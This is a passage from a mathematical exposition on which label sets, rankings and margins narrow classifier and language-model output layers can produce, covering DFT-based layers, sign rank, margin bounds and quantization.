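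The same condition appears in signal processing, where the aim is to recover a long list of nonnegative numbers from fewer measurements. Wang and colleagues collect three equivalent forms of it. The first is the condition on null vectors. The second is that any nonnegative list with at most k nonzero entries is the only nonnegative list that fits its measurements. These two are equivalent because subtracting one nonnegative list from another with the same measurements gives a null vector, whose negative entries can only occur where the subtracted list is positive. The third is that the rows of W are the corners of a k-neighborly polytope, a shape with flat sides in which every k corners span a face.

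Wang and colleagues also prove that a layer with fewer features than labels needs at least 2k + 1 features to meet the condition. With d features, any d + 1 rows have a nontrivial combination that sums to zero, and its coefficients give a null vector. If d is at most 2k, this vector has at most 2k + 1 nonzero entries, so at most k are positive or at most k are negative. Reversing the signs if necessary gives a null vector that violates the criterion.

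For sets of up to 80 diagnosis codes, the criterion shows that no layer with 160 or fewer features can produce every set, whatever its weights. Counting regions could not rule out layers with 82 or more features. A 50-feature layer cannot produce every set of up to 25 codes, and solving one system of equations for any 51 of its rows finds a set of at most 25 codes that it cannot produce.

Having enough features does not ensure that the condition holds. Wang and colleagues give the probability that a null vector without negative entries exists when the weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution. This probability approaches 1 as the number of labels grows, if the number of features stays below half the number of labels. A layer with such a null vector cannot even mark every label as absent. Trained layers differ from these random ones because most labels are absent in most of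 their training examples. The distribution of the weights also matters. Wang and colleagues prove that random weights of 0 and 1, together with one column of ones, very probably satisfy the condition for a k that grows in proportion to the number of labels, provided the number of features does too.

### Why the condition is hard to test

*Sparse Recovery of Positive Signals with Minimal Expansion* (2009) gives a form of the criterion that can be checked separately for each group of k labels: no nonzero null vector may have all its entries outside the group nonnegative. Linear programming can test one group, but for larger k there are far too many groups to go through, as with the label sets themselves.

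Checking every possible certificate instead does not help much. No certificate needs more than d + 1 rows, so it is enough to examine each group of that size. For a fixed number of features, the number of groups grows only polynomially with the number of labels. But the clinical model has about 10^135 groups of 51 rows, too many to examine. Grivas rejects this approach for the same reason and tests chosen outputs one at a time.

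Probably no method is fast for every possible layer. In *The Computational Complexity of the Restricted Isometry Property, the Nullspace Property*, Tillmann and Pfetsch (2012) prove that computing a matrix's spark is NP-hard, which means at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. The spark is the smallest number of nonzero entries in any nonzero null vector of the matrix.

The criterion here counts only positive entries, while the spark counts all nonzero ones, but a short construction connects them. For any matrix A, let W^T consist of A next to a block of zeros, with two identity matrices side by side below them. This layer has two labels for each column of A, and its null vectors are exactly the lists (u, −u) for which Au = 0. Every nonzero entry of u appears once with each sign, so the number of positive entries in (u, −u) equals the number of nonzero entries in u. A fast test of the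 criterion could therefore be repeated for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on to find the spark of A, so testing the criterion for arbitrary layers is also NP-hard.

Tillmann and Pfetsch's other main result, on the nullspace property, does not transfer as directly because that property compares the sizes of the entries in a null vector, while the criterion for label sets depends only on the entries' signs.

NP-hardness describes the worst case over all matrices, so a particular trained layer may still be easy to test. The NP-hardness result also does not apply when k is fixed at a small number such as 1 or 2. Disproving a guarantee can be much easier than proving it, because a single null vector with k or fewer positive entries disproves it.

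## Building a layer that can produce every sparse label set

Testing whether an arbitrary layer can produce every sparse label set is NP-hard, but a designer can avoid the test by choosing weights for which a short proof shows that the layer can.

### Softmax rows of equal length

In a softmax layer without a bias, every class is argmaxable if all the rows of W have the same length and no two are identical. Class t scores highest when the feature vector is its own row, w_t. If each row has length c, class t scores w_t · w_t = c², and any other class scores c² cos θ, where θ is the angle between its row and w_t. That score is less than c² because the two rows have the same length but differ, so cos θ < 1.

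A network can use this by dividing each row by its length before computing the scores. Training can still change each row's direction. Two features are enough, as the example of weight vectors on a circle showed. Godey and Artzi prove that two features also allow the top token to have any probability, to any desired precision. This works on the circle because the top token's probability rises continuously from 1/n as the feature vector grows from length zero.

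The guarantee still holds with a bias if the features can be large enough. At the feature vector s × w_t, the score of class t minus the score of another class is s c²(1 − cos θ) plus the difference between their biases, where c is the length of each weight vector and θ is the angle between the two classes' weight vectors. This total is positive when s is large enough. An encoder that ends in tanh may not reach such an s, because tanh keeps every feature between −1 and 1.

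Making the rows of W equal in length removes some flexibility. The rows are the corners of a polytope, a flat-sided shape in any number of dimensions, and Grivas notes that some polytopes have no version whose corners all lie on a sphere. A layer with equal-length rows cannot take those shapes.

### The leading k classes in order

Some applications need more than the top-scoring class. A search engine shows a ranked list, and top-k sampling depends on which k tokens score highest. Grivas's thesis states that 2k features are enough to produce every possible ranking of the top k classes, however many classes there are. It proves that the layer can separate any k classes from the rest, but only asserts that those k classes can appear in every order. An explicit construction confirms that they can.

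Give each class i its own angle t_i on a circle, and use these 2k weights as its row:

cos t_i, sin t_i, cos 2t_i, sin 2t_i, …, cos kt_i, sin kt_i

A feature vector now describes a wave, a sum of sines and cosines with up to k cycles per turn, and the score of each class is the height of the wave at its angle. Suppose that classes A and B should lead. The wave

−(1 − cos(t − t_A)) × (1 − cos(t − t_B))

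is zero at A and B and negative everywhere else. Multiplying it out gives a constant plus sines and cosines with at most two cycles. The constant adds the same amount to every score, so we can drop it. A and B then tie for first place, ahead of all the others. For k classes, the product has k factors and at most k cycles.

A sum of waves of this kind and a constant can take any chosen values at any k different angles. Adding a tiny multiple of a suitable sum therefore breaks the tie among the top k classes, putting them in any chosen order while keeping them above all other classes.

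With 20 features, a layer built this way could rank any ten tokens from Olmo's vocabulary highest, in any order. There are roughly 10^50 such rankings, though some would depend on tiny differences in score. Grivas has not tested this layer in a trained network.

The thesis also suggests using the same weights to get around the limit on probability distributions that Yang and colleagues described. Instead of applying softmax, the network would treat the feature vector as a weighted average of the rows of W, with the probabilities as the weights. If at most k tokens have a nonzero probability, only one list of probabilities fits, and a linear program can find it. However, the encoder would have to produce exactly the right vector, because almost no nearby vector is a weighted average of only k rows.

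### Choosing which label sets to keep

Cover's formula shows that no similar construction can produce all 2^n sets of n labels when the layer has fewer features than labels, so the designer has to decide which sets the layer must be able to produce.

Grivas and colleagues chose the k-active sets because people labeling by hand rarely give one example many labels. They based k on the data, as with the limit of 80 codes for MIMIC-III. BioASQ allows at most 50 headings per abstract. In OpenImages, a collection of labeled photographs, the training images have up to 45 labels, and the researchers set k to 50. Most examples in all three datasets have 20 labels or fewer. Grivas cautions that the assumption may fail when software assigns the labels, or when researchers recast another kind of prediction as labeling.

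Most sets in such a family will never occur, but nobody has to predict which ones future patients will need.

### Minors and sign changes

The proof uses the number of sign changes in a label set, read from left to right in the order of the rows of W. The set +−−+ has two sign changes and +−+− has three.

It also uses determinants. A determinant is a single number calculated from the entries of a square table. It is zero exactly when one row is a weighted sum of the others, and it switches sign when two rows trade places. A maximal minor of W is the determinant of the square table formed by any d of its rows, in their original order. Grivas and colleagues require all maximal minors of W to be nonzero and have the same sign. Mathematicians call the family of such matrices the totally positive Grassmannian.

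With two features, the minor of rows (p, q) and (r, s) is ps − qr. It is positive when the second row lies counterclockwise from the first by less than half a turn. The researchers give an example with the rows (1, 0), (0.5, 0.7), (0, 1) and (−0.5, 0.5). All six minors lie between 0.5 and 1, so each row lies counterclockwise from the ones before it. As the feature vector turns counterclockwise, the labels switch off in list order, from ++++ to −+++, −−++, −−−+ and −−−−, and then switch on again in the same order. Each of the eight label sets has at most one sign change.

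The same limit holds for any number of features. If all maximal minors are nonzero and have the same sign, no argmaxable label set has more than d − 1 sign changes. Grivas and colleagues take this result from a 1961 book by Gantmakher and Krein, but it also follows from the certificates of impossibility in the previous section.

Any d + 1 rows of W can be multiplied by numbers, not all zero, so that they sum to zero. The same multipliers make the scores of the corresponding labels sum to zero for every feature vector. By Cramer's rule, a standard formula for solving linear equations, the multiplier of each row can be the determinant of the other d rows, with every second multiplier reversed in sign. The determinants all have the same sign here, so the multipliers alternate between positive and negative. If some feature vector gave scores with d or more sign changes, we could pick d + 1 labels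 whose scores also alternate. Multiplying each of these scores by its multiplier would give d + 1 numbers of the same sign, which could not sum to zero. Therefore, no feature vector can give scores with d or more sign changes.

This rules out label sets with too many sign changes. A counting argument shows that the layer can produce all the others. The first sign can be + or −, and a set with i sign changes has them in i of the n − 1 gaps between neighboring labels, so there are 2 × C(n−1, i) such sets. Summing over i from 0 to d − 1 gives exactly Cover's number of argmaxable sets. His formula applies because nonzero minors mean that the rows are in general position. Since every argmaxable set has at most d − 1 sign changes and the two counts are equal, every set with at most d − 1 sign changes is argmaxable.

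The present labels in a k-active set form at most k unbroken runs. Each run adds at most two sign changes, one where it starts and one where it ends, so the set has at most 2k. Setting d − 1 = 2k shows that d = 2k + 1 features are enough for every k-active set.

The layer can also produce many larger sets. The argmaxable sets are those whose present labels form at most k runs, of any length, when the list is treated as a circle with the last label next to the first. For the clinical task, with k = 80, there are about 10^347 such sets, of which only about 10^197 have 80 codes or fewer.

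### The discrete Fourier transform layer

Many matrices meet the condition on minors. Grivas and colleagues use sines and cosines, spacing the n labels evenly around a circle at the angles t_i = 2π(i − 1)/n. Row i of the DFT layer is

(1/√n) × (1, √2 cos t_i, √2 sin t_i, …, √2 cos kt_i, √2 sin kt_i)

These are the weights from the ranking construction with a constant column added. The factors 1/√n and √2 give every column length 1. They do not affect which label sets are argmaxable, because the encoder can rescale a feature to compensate.

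Grivas and colleagues derive the condition on minors from known results about cyclic polytopes, whose corners lie along a curve of this kind. The condition also follows from the fact that a wave with at most k cycles per turn, plus a constant, has at most 2k zeros per turn unless it is zero everywhere. No nonzero feature vector can therefore give 2k + 1 labels a score of zero, so any 2k + 1 rows have a nonzero determinant. These determinants all have the same sign because the angles of one group of labels can slide to those of any other, staying in order and never meeting, while the determinant changes smoothly without reaching zero.

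We can also write down a feature vector for any k-active set without using determinants. Wherever two neighbors on the circle have different signs, we choose the angle s halfway between them. The number of such angles is even and at most 2k. The product of the factors sin((t − s)/2), one for each chosen angle, is a wave that crosses zero at exactly those angles. Each pair of factors contributes at most one cycle, so the wave has at most k cycles. If all its signs are reversed, we multiply it by −1.

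The fixed columns add little computation. Multiplying a feature vector by an ordinary matrix takes n × (2k + 1) multiplications, or about 1.4 million for 8,921 codes and k = 80. The fast Fourier transform, which calculates all n heights of a wave together, takes a number of steps proportional to n log n. With base-2 logarithms, n log n is about 117,000, although the number of operations is some multiple of that. To use the transform, the program treats the features as the strengths of the k frequencies, sets all higher frequencies to zero and runs the transform in reverse.

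The output layer does not have to train or store these columns, but the encoder has to produce a feature for each one. In the clinical model, a linear map turns 500 numbers from the earlier layers into features, so 161 more features require 80,500 more weights, about as many as nine trainable columns in the output layer. Grivas and colleagues also place trainable columns beside the fixed ones. This keeps the guarantee because the encoder can always set the features for the trainable columns to zero.

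### A layer with four labels

For four labels and k = 1, the angles are 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Without the scaling factors, the rows are (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1), (1, −1, 0) and (1, 0, −1), which form the four-label layer from the previous section. Each of its four maximal minors equals 2, so the proof applies. A feature vector (a, b, c) produces the scores a + b, a + c, a − b and a − c.

| Feature vector | Scores | Label set |
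|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0, 0) | −1, −1, −1, −1 | −−−− |
| (−1, 2, 0) | 1, −1, −3, −1 | +−−− |
| (−1, 0, 2) | −1, 1, −1, −3 | −+−− |
| (−1, −2, 0) | −3, −1, 1, −1 | −−+− |
| (−1, 0, −2) | −1, −3, −1, 1 | −−−+ |
| (0, 1, 1) | 1, 1, −1, −1 | ++−− |
| (0, −1, 1) | −1, 1, 1, −1 | −++− |

The first five rows cover every set with at most one label. The feature vector for +−−− gives the wave 2 cos t − 1, which is positive only within 60 degrees of the first label. Reversing the sign of every feature gives the seven opposite label sets, for a total of 14.

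The two remaining sets, +−+− and −+−+, are the ones the null vectors ruled out in the previous section. Each has three sign changes, but at most two are possible with three features.

### Why fewer columns are not enough

The previous section showed that a narrow layer needs at least 2k + 1 features to produce every k-active set, so the DFT layer uses the smallest possible number. Grivas's thesis left this as a conjecture, but the null-vector argument proves it.

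The thesis also conjectures that 2k features are the minimum for ranking the top k classes, and this follows from the same bound. Suppose that a softmax layer with d features can produce every top-k ranking. Adding a column of ones lets the network subtract a common threshold from all scores. To make any group of up to k classes positive and the rest negative, the network can rank that group first and place the threshold just below the group's lowest score. A threshold above all the scores gives the empty set. The enlarged layer has d + 1 features and can produce every k-active set. If it is still narrow, d + 1 must be at least 2k + 1, so d must be at least 2k.

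In complexity theory, this is a question about the sign rank of a table. The table has a row for each wanted label set, a column for each label, and a + or − in each cell to show whether the set includes that label. Its sign rank is the smallest rank of any real matrix whose entries have those signs. This is also the fewest features a layer can have and still produce every label set in the table.

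The same question arises for search systems that represent queries and documents as vectors, with documents in place of labels and each query's vector as the feature vector. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) state in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* that the table of all sets with exactly k labels has sign rank 2k + 1 when n is at least 3k + 1. They credit the upper bound to Alon, Frankl and Rödl (1985) and the lower bound to Alon, Moran and Yehudayoff (2016).

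The same argument explains the condition on n. With 2k features or fewer, any group of 2k + 1 labels has an impossible combination in which at most k of them are present. Turning it into a set of exactly k labels may require adding up to k labels from outside the group, so the argument needs 3k + 1 labels in total.

With fewer labels, two features can be enough even for k = 1. For example, three labels can have rows of length 1 that are 120 degrees apart. When the feature vector equals one of these rows, that row's label scores 1 and the other two score −1/2, so the layer can produce all three sets of exactly one label. But the three scores always add up to zero, so it cannot produce the empty set.

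An application that uses only some of the k-active sets may need fewer features. Grivas and colleagues cite experiments by Neumann, Gemulla and Miettinen (2016) and by Chanpuriya and colleagues (2020) in which many real datasets had a small sign rank. However, a layer fitted to the sets in one dataset is not guaranteed to be able to produce a new combination of labels.

### A patient with 81 codes

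The choice of k depends on past data, and a future case may exceed it. A patient with 81 codes falls outside the guarantee for k = 80. The layer can still produce the right set if at least two of the codes are neighbors on the circle, because the codes then form at most 80 runs. For 81 codes picked at random from the 8,921, the probability of this is about 52 percent. A set of 82 codes needs two pairs of neighbors, and the probability falls to about 17 percent. These figures are for the fixed columns alone, and trainable columns can only add to the sets the layer can produce.

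A designer can also allow a safety margin, since increasing k by one adds only two columns. Raising k from 80 to 100 would add 40 columns to the clinical model and 20,000 weights to the map that supplies their features.

The guarantee for sets of up to k labels holds whatever the order of the labels, because rearranging the rows does not change how many labels a set contains. For sets of more than k labels, the order determines which ones the layer can produce. In the four-label example, the layer cannot output only the first and third labels. If those two often occur together, swapping the second and third rows makes them neighbors, which lets the layer produce that pair.

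Grivas suggests placing labels that often occur together next to each other. Finding such an order could be treated as a version of the traveling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. The labels would be the cities, and those that often occur together would be close to each other. A good order would help most with patients who have many related diagnoses, since those diagnoses would form a few long runs.

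The guarantee also holds when the cutoff for a positive prediction changes. Users often replace the usual probability of one half with another value, sometimes a different one for each label, which is equivalent to adding a bias to each score. If a feature vector gives every score the right sign, multiplying the vector by a large enough number puts each score on the correct side of its cutoff. As with softmax, the encoder must be able to produce features that large.

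This construction does not guarantee accurate predictions. The proof holds even if the encoder returns the same feature vector for every patient's notes, in which case the network assigns every patient the same codes.

### Designs that need a different proof

Grivas and colleagues left open whether three other designs have unargmaxable outputs. One divides the labels into groups so that they do not all share the same features. The output layer could produce every label set if each group had its own features, at least as many as it has labels, and the rows in each group were linearly independent. If a group had fewer features than labels, the layer could not produce some combinations of that group's labels, and the designer could use a DFT layer for that group.

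Another design changes the classifier with the input. A medical coding model by Mullenbach and colleagues (2018) weights the parts of a note differently for each code, so each code has its own feature vector. Cover's count assumes that all labels share one feature vector, so it does not apply directly. But the model calculates all the vectors from the same note, so they are not independent, and a proof would have to establish which combinations can occur.

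The remaining design predicts the labels one after another, as a language model writes words, until it chooses a stop symbol. This largely removes the output layer's limit on label sets. A layer with 50 features normally has to encode a whole label set in 50 numbers, but a model that lists 80 codes and then stops uses 81 feature vectors, or 4,050 numbers. At each step it only has to choose one of 8,922 options, which are the codes and the stop symbol. Rows of equal length make every option argmaxable, and for an ordinary trained layer, 8,922 checks would show whether every option is. If every option is argmaxable and the encoder could return any feature vector at any step, the model could produce every label set of any size.

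Godey and Artzi reach the same conclusion for language models that always choose the most likely token. Their proof assumes that the encoder can map each distinct context to any feature vector. For a coding model, the context is the note and the codes chosen so far, so this assumption would have to hold again after every code.

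## How much noise a guaranteed output can withstand

A proof that an output is argmaxable shows that some region of feature space produces it, but that region may be too thin for a real encoder to hit. Rounding errors, small changes in the input and imperfect training shift the feature vector, and in a thin region a tiny shift can change the prediction.

Grivas and colleagues therefore define a stricter property. A label set is ε-argmaxable if some feature vector still produces it no matter which noise vector of length ε or less is added. This means a ball of radius ε fits inside the label set's region, so the linear program that checks whether a label set is possible also measures how robust it is.

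### A margin that ignores scale

The radius depends on the size of the box. Research on search systems avoids this problem by giving every row and every feature vector length 1. The margin m of a label set is then the largest number for which some feature vector scores at least m on every present label and at most −m on every absent one. Since the rows have length 1, each score is a distance to a boundary, so m is the radius of a ball around a feature vector of length 1.

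In the three-label example, the region for +−+ is a 45-degree wedge. A feature vector down its middle is 22.5 degrees from each edge, so the margin is sin 22.5°, or about 0.38. The region for +++ spans 90 degrees and has a margin of about 0.71.

Grivas and colleagues also count how many label sets have a radius of at least 1, which they assume is ample for easy prediction. Their box extends to 10,000, so a radius of 1 corresponds to a margin of at most one ten-thousandth.

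A margin in feature space also protects against changes to the input. Bangachev and colleagues show that if the encoder's output moves at most L times as far as its input, any change to the input smaller than m/L leaves the prediction unchanged.

### More labels, thinner regions

The DFT layer spaces its labels evenly around a circle, so adding labels brings neighbors closer together. To mark one label as present and its neighbors as absent, the wave of scores has to cross zero twice within a short arc. For k = 1, the wave is a constant plus a single cosine, and we can calculate the best margin for a set with one label exactly. If neighbors are θ = 360°/n apart, it is

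(1 − cos θ) / √(6 + 3(1 + cos θ)²)

| Labels | Margin of a single-label set |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.048 |
| 100 | 0.00047 |
| 1,000 | 0.0000047 |
| 8,921 | 0.00000006 |

The margin shrinks by a factor of about 100 when the number of labels grows tenfold. With 8,921 labels, the margin is about as small as the relative rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic.

Grivas calls this problem hyperplane overcrowding and explains it with determinants. The squared maximal minors of the DFT matrix add up to 1, and more labels mean more minors, so most minors must become small. This explanation is incomplete, because the rows also get shorter as n grows. If we rescale the rows to length 1, the average squared minor no longer falls toward zero. A more direct cause is that neighboring rows are close together.

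Grivas and colleagues found the same effect when they computed the 1st percentile of the regions' radii, which shrank as they added labels. For k of 3 or more, some regions became too small for the solver to detect.

### Trainable columns widen the regions

The paper addresses this with the trainable columns beside the fixed ones, which it calls slack variables. The guarantee still holds because the encoder can set the features for these columns to zero.

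The margin may no longer hold, because noise now also disturbs the new features. When those features are zero, the distance to a boundary is the old score divided by the length of the longer row. In the clinical model, the fixed part of each row has length 0.13, so if the trainable part has length 1, the distance at that point falls to less than a seventh of its previous value. The new columns help because they let the encoder move to a better point.

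Extra columns usually helped in the experiments. Adding 16 random columns was enough to enlarge the regions that had become too small. In models trained for BioASQ, the number of test label sets with a radius of at least 1, out of 10,000, rose from 8,174 with 25 trainable columns to 9,925 with 50 and all 10,000 with 100. These counts are medians over three training runs.

With 25 columns, an ordinary layer could produce only 880 of the label sets in the BioASQ test data, but 879 of those had a radius of at least 1. Training seems to give an ordinary layer either a fairly large region for a label set or none, whereas the DFT layer's construction guarantees many more regions, which can be very thin.

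### How many features a margin requires

In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) ask how many features a search system needs so that every possible set of k documents has a query that retrieves it by a given margin. Documents again take the place of labels, and all vectors have length 1. A set has margin γ if, for that query, each of its documents scores at least 2γ higher than every document outside it.

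The margin γ allows a different cutoff for each query, while m fixes the cutoff at zero, so γ is at least m. Conversely, adding one feature to the layer can supply the cutoff, and the resulting m is at least γ/2.

If all sets of k out of n documents have margin γ, the number of features d must satisfy

C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d

The proof packs balls into a larger ball:

- Take two different sets and a document that belongs only to the first and another that belongs only to the second. The first set's query scores the first document at least 2γ higher, and the second set's query does the reverse.
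- The difference between the two query vectors therefore has a product of at least 4γ with the difference between the two document vectors. The latter has length at most 2, so the queries are at least 2γ apart.
- Balls of radius γ around all the queries cannot overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. Volume grows with the d-th power of the radius, so at most ((1 + γ)/γ)^d balls fit.

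Weller and colleagues calculate the bound for γ = 0.1, which they consider roughly standard in practice. Some of their minimum numbers of features are:

| Documents | k = 2 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 | 23 | 135 | only one set |
| 1 million | 12 | 52 | 425 | 3,296 |
| 1 billion | 17 | 81 | 713 | 6,177 |

They compare these numbers with the feature counts of web-scale search systems, most of which use fewer than 1,000, and of the largest research models, which use about 4,096.

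The packing argument also limits how many outputs in a family can have a given margin. With 161 features, at most about 10^168 of the 10^197 sets of exactly 80 diagnosis codes, or one in 10^29, can have a margin of 0.1, although the DFT layer with 161 features can produce all 10^197.

### The largest possible margin

An averaging argument shows that for large k, a margin of 0.1 is impossible in any number of dimensions. Suppose that every set of k labels has margin γ. Then for each set, the average score of its labels exceeds the average score of all other labels by at least 2γ. This gap is the dot product of the feature vector with the average row of the set minus the average row of the rest. Since the feature vector has length 1, the difference vector must have length at least 2γ.

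Now choose the k labels at random. Their average row tends to lie close to the average of all rows, just as the mean of a random sample lies close to the mean of the population. When n is much larger than k, the average squared length of the difference is at most about 1/k, so for at least one set the length is at most about 1/√k. It follows that

γ ≤ 1/(2√k), approximately

At k = 25, the limit on the margin is 0.1. For larger k, no layer with many labels can give all sets a margin of 0.1, however many features it has.

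Bangachev and colleagues prove the same limit for m by a different method and show that a layer with n + 1 features comes close to it. The layer gives each label its own axis. For a set of k labels, the feature vector points equally along their k axes, so it scores 1/√k on each of those labels and zero on the others. The extra feature places the cutoff about halfway between these two scores. For k = 80, the margin is 0.053 and the limit is 0.056.

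The last two columns of the table therefore assume a margin that no layer can achieve. The largest possible margin is about 0.05 for k = 100 and about 0.016 for k = 1,000. The entries are still true as lower bounds, but 425 is not an estimate of how many features would be enough. If we put the largest possible margin into the formula, the minimum for a million documents falls from 425 to 335 for k = 100, and from 3,296 to 1,899 for k = 1,000. These sets require 2,000 features even without a margin, which is more than the 1,899 the formula gives. The columns for k = 2 and k = 10 remain valid, because the largest possible margins there, about 0.35 and 0.16, are above the margin the table assumes.

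A large margin can also extend the guarantee to sets of more than k labels, such as those of the patient with 81 codes. Bangachev and colleagues show that if all sets of k labels have margin m, the layer can also separate every set of up to k + 2mk/(1 − m) labels from the rest, provided that the cutoff can change with the input. They construct the feature vector for a larger set by adding up the vectors for all groups of k labels within it. With k = 80 and a margin of 0.053, this covers sets of up to 88 codes.

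### Keeping the margin with fewer features

The main result of Bangachev and colleagues is that a layer with far fewer features than labels can preserve most of the margin. To achieve a margin of order 1/√k for every set of k labels out of n, the layer needs a number of features proportional to k log(n/k), and that many is enough.

Their proof that few features suffice starts with the convex hull used in the test for impossible label sets, in which the rows of absent labels are negated. The largest margin for a possible set is the distance from zero to this hull. For +−+ in the three-label example, the nearest point of the hull is midway between (0, −1) and (0.71, 0.71), which gives the margin of 0.38 found above.

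The researchers then take a layer with many features and a large margin and randomly project its rows onto fewer features. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, such a projection can nearly preserve the lengths of any finite list of vectors, and the number of features it requires grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. A hull contains infinitely many points, but each lies within 1/√T of an average of T corners. There are finitely many such averages, and with T of order 1/m², they are close enough to the hull's points to be used in place of the whole hull.

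There are at most (2n)^T such averages across all label sets, and the logarithm of that number is of order (log n)/m². The projected hulls therefore stay almost as far from zero as before, and each label set still has a suitable feature vector. When m is about 1/(2√k), this requires order k log n features. A separate argument, based on work by Candès and Tao (2005) on recovering sparse signals, reduces this to order k log(n/k) for layers with independent, normally distributed weights.

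An earlier proof by Ben-David, Eiron and Simon (2002) also used random projection, but it preserved the score of every label for every label set. There are so many sets that this took on the order of k² log n features. The new proof only shows that suitable feature vectors exist after the projection, without projecting the feature vectors themselves.

To show that so many features are necessary, Bangachev and colleagues use packing again, but with sums of rows instead of queries. They choose many groups of about k/8 labels so that any two groups share less than half their members. Within each group, they add or subtract the rows to make the total as short as possible. The averaging argument limits the length of each total, and the margin keeps the totals of different groups apart. Relative to their lengths, the totals are much farther apart than the queries in the earlier proof. This removes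 a factor of log k by which the bound from Weller and colleagues fell short.

These results give the required number of features only up to a constant factor. For n = 8,921 codes and k = 80, k log(n/k) is about 377. With the constants from the projection proof, keeping half of the largest margin would take more than eight million features, while the layer with an axis for each label needs only 8,922. The actual requirement is probably far lower than eight million, but the proof gives no useful figure for a problem of this size.

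A designer may also accept a smaller margin. Bangachev and colleagues give a construction with on the order of k² features whose margin shrinks only as a fixed power of 1/n. For k = 80, k² is 6,400, so the construction is more useful for small k and very large collections. Applications that need only some of the k-active sets may allow a larger margin, in which case the projection result requires fewer features.

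### The margin of the smallest layer

At the other extreme is a layer with only 2k + 1 features, the minimum for producing every k-active set. Bangachev and colleagues analyze a version that uses the powers 1, t, t², …, t^(2k) of evenly spaced numbers between −1 and 1 in place of sines and cosines. They prove that its margin is greater than

(2n)^(−2k) × (2k)^(−1/4)

The score of each label is a product of up to 2k factors, and a factor can be as small as 1/n. For n = 8,921 and k = 80, the formula gives a lower bound on the margin of about 10^−681. The true margin may be larger, and another layer with 161 features may have a larger one still. The proven upper limit for such layers is about 0.056, almost 680 orders of magnitude above the lower bound.

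For the DFT layer itself we can narrow the range. A similar calculation with the product of sines from the previous section shows that its margin is at least about 10^−602. For an upper bound, consider 161 neighboring labels of which every second one is present, 80 in all:

- Multiply their scores by the binomial coefficients C(160, 0), C(160, 1), …, C(160, 160), with alternating signs. The signs of the scores also alternate, so all the products have the same sign, and their sum is at least 2^160 × m in size.
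- The labels are only 2π/n apart, and a wave with at most k cycles per turn and a height of at most 1 cannot change that fast. By Bernstein's inequality, which bounds how steep such a wave can be, the sum is at most (2πk/n)^(2k).

Dividing gives a margin of at most (πk/n)^(2k), or about 10^−248.

The smallest positive number in standard 64-bit arithmetic is about 5 × 10^−324, so a computer would store 10^−681 as zero. It can store 10^−248, but each score is a sum of 161 products with a typical rounding error of around 10^−16, so the sign of the score would depend on the rounding. Larger features would not help, because the error would grow with them. The fixed columns therefore guarantee the worst label sets only in exact arithmetic, and a real network depends on its trainable columns to produce those sets. Few patients will have codes that form such a set, and the BioASQ results show that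 test sets can have much larger regions once a layer has enough trainable columns.

### Storing vectors with fewer digits

Search systems often round their vectors to save memory, which is called quantization. Bangachev and colleagues prove that vectors with margin m keep at least half of it if we replace each one with the nearest entry in a suitable list of at most (1 + 8/m)^d vectors, where d is the number of features per vector. This formula gives just over 7 bits per feature for a margin of 0.053 and more than 2,200 for a margin of 10^−681.

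Counting gives a lower limit on the number of bits a feature vector needs. A vector stored in B bits has at most 2^B possible values, and each value produces one label set. Covering all sets of up to 80 codes therefore takes at least 655 bits, or slightly more than 4 for each of 161 features. With one bit per feature, the layer would need at least 655 features. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (Wikum, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) reports that Okajima and Yoshida (2026) examine further limits from quantization. It also notes that this whole line of work assumes optimally placed document vectors.

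*HAKARI-Bench* (2026) compares two common rounding formats. The int8 format divides the range of each feature into 256 levels, and the binary format keeps only the sign. If the features of a unit vector range up to about three times their typical size, int8 moves the vector by at most about 0.012, well within a margin of 0.053. With normally distributed features, the binary format moves it by about 0.64, more than any margin that all sets of k labels can have.

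Rounding errors partly cancel, so actual losses are smaller than this worst case. In *Bekko Embedding* (2026), int8 search came close to full precision when the system rescored the top 100 results with the original vectors. Binary vectors lost more, especially with few features. The choice of rounding levels also matters, because small features can all round to zero. *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026) warns that the vector then loses part of its direction. These tests measure average search quality on benchmark tasks, so a system can do well on them even if many possible sets of documents have almost no margin.

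### A layer with large guaranteed regions

In the 2023 preprint of their paper, Grivas and colleagues asked whether an output layer could guarantee ε-argmaxability for a large ε. In a thesis, Grivas also asked how many features this would take. The 2026 results answer much of this in theory by establishing how large the guaranteed margin can be and how the number of features must grow to reach that order of magnitude.

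They do not yet provide a layer that a hospital could use. The construction draws its weights at random and succeeds with high probability, but no known test can efficiently confirm that a particular draw has succeeded. The experiments by Bangachev and colleagues place vectors freely, without an encoder, for at most 240 documents and k = 2 or 3. Nobody appears to have trained a classifier with such a layer yet.

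A first attempt could replace the fixed sines and cosines with fixed random columns and keep the trainable columns beside them. Training would have to limit the length of the trainable part of each row, because long rows can destroy a guaranteed margin. If that part is never longer than the fixed part, the margin at the guaranteed feature vector shrinks by at most a factor of √2. Experiments could then show whether 8,921 codes need several hundred random columns or several thousand, although a linear program can measure the margin only for a sample of label sets.

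## Whether the whole network can reach an output

The checks and proofs so far let the feature vector take any value, or any value inside a box. A real encoder may not be able to produce all of these vectors. How much of feature space it can reach depends partly on its design, above all on the last step before the output layer.

### What the final normalization step allows

Virtually all widely used language models normalize the feature vector just before the output layer, as Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) point out in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*. RMS normalization, the simpler of the two common methods, divides every feature by the root mean square of all d features. This keeps the vector's direction but sets its length to √d, so the vector lies on a sphere. Most models then multiply each feature i by a trained scale γ_i, which stretches the sphere into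 an ellipsoid. Some also add a trained shift β_i, which moves the ellipsoid's center away from the origin.

Finlayson and colleagues generated outputs with Olmo 2 7B, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 8B and GPT-oss, and measured their distance from each model's ellipsoid. Every model's outputs were several orders of magnitude closer to its own ellipsoid than to any other model's.

*The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) expresses the restriction as equations. The scores of a layer with n tokens and d features satisfy n − d linear equations because the layer is narrow, and one quadratic equation because of the normalization. The Olmo layer described earlier has 100,352 tokens and 4,096 features, so its scores satisfy 96,256 linear equations in addition to the quadratic one.

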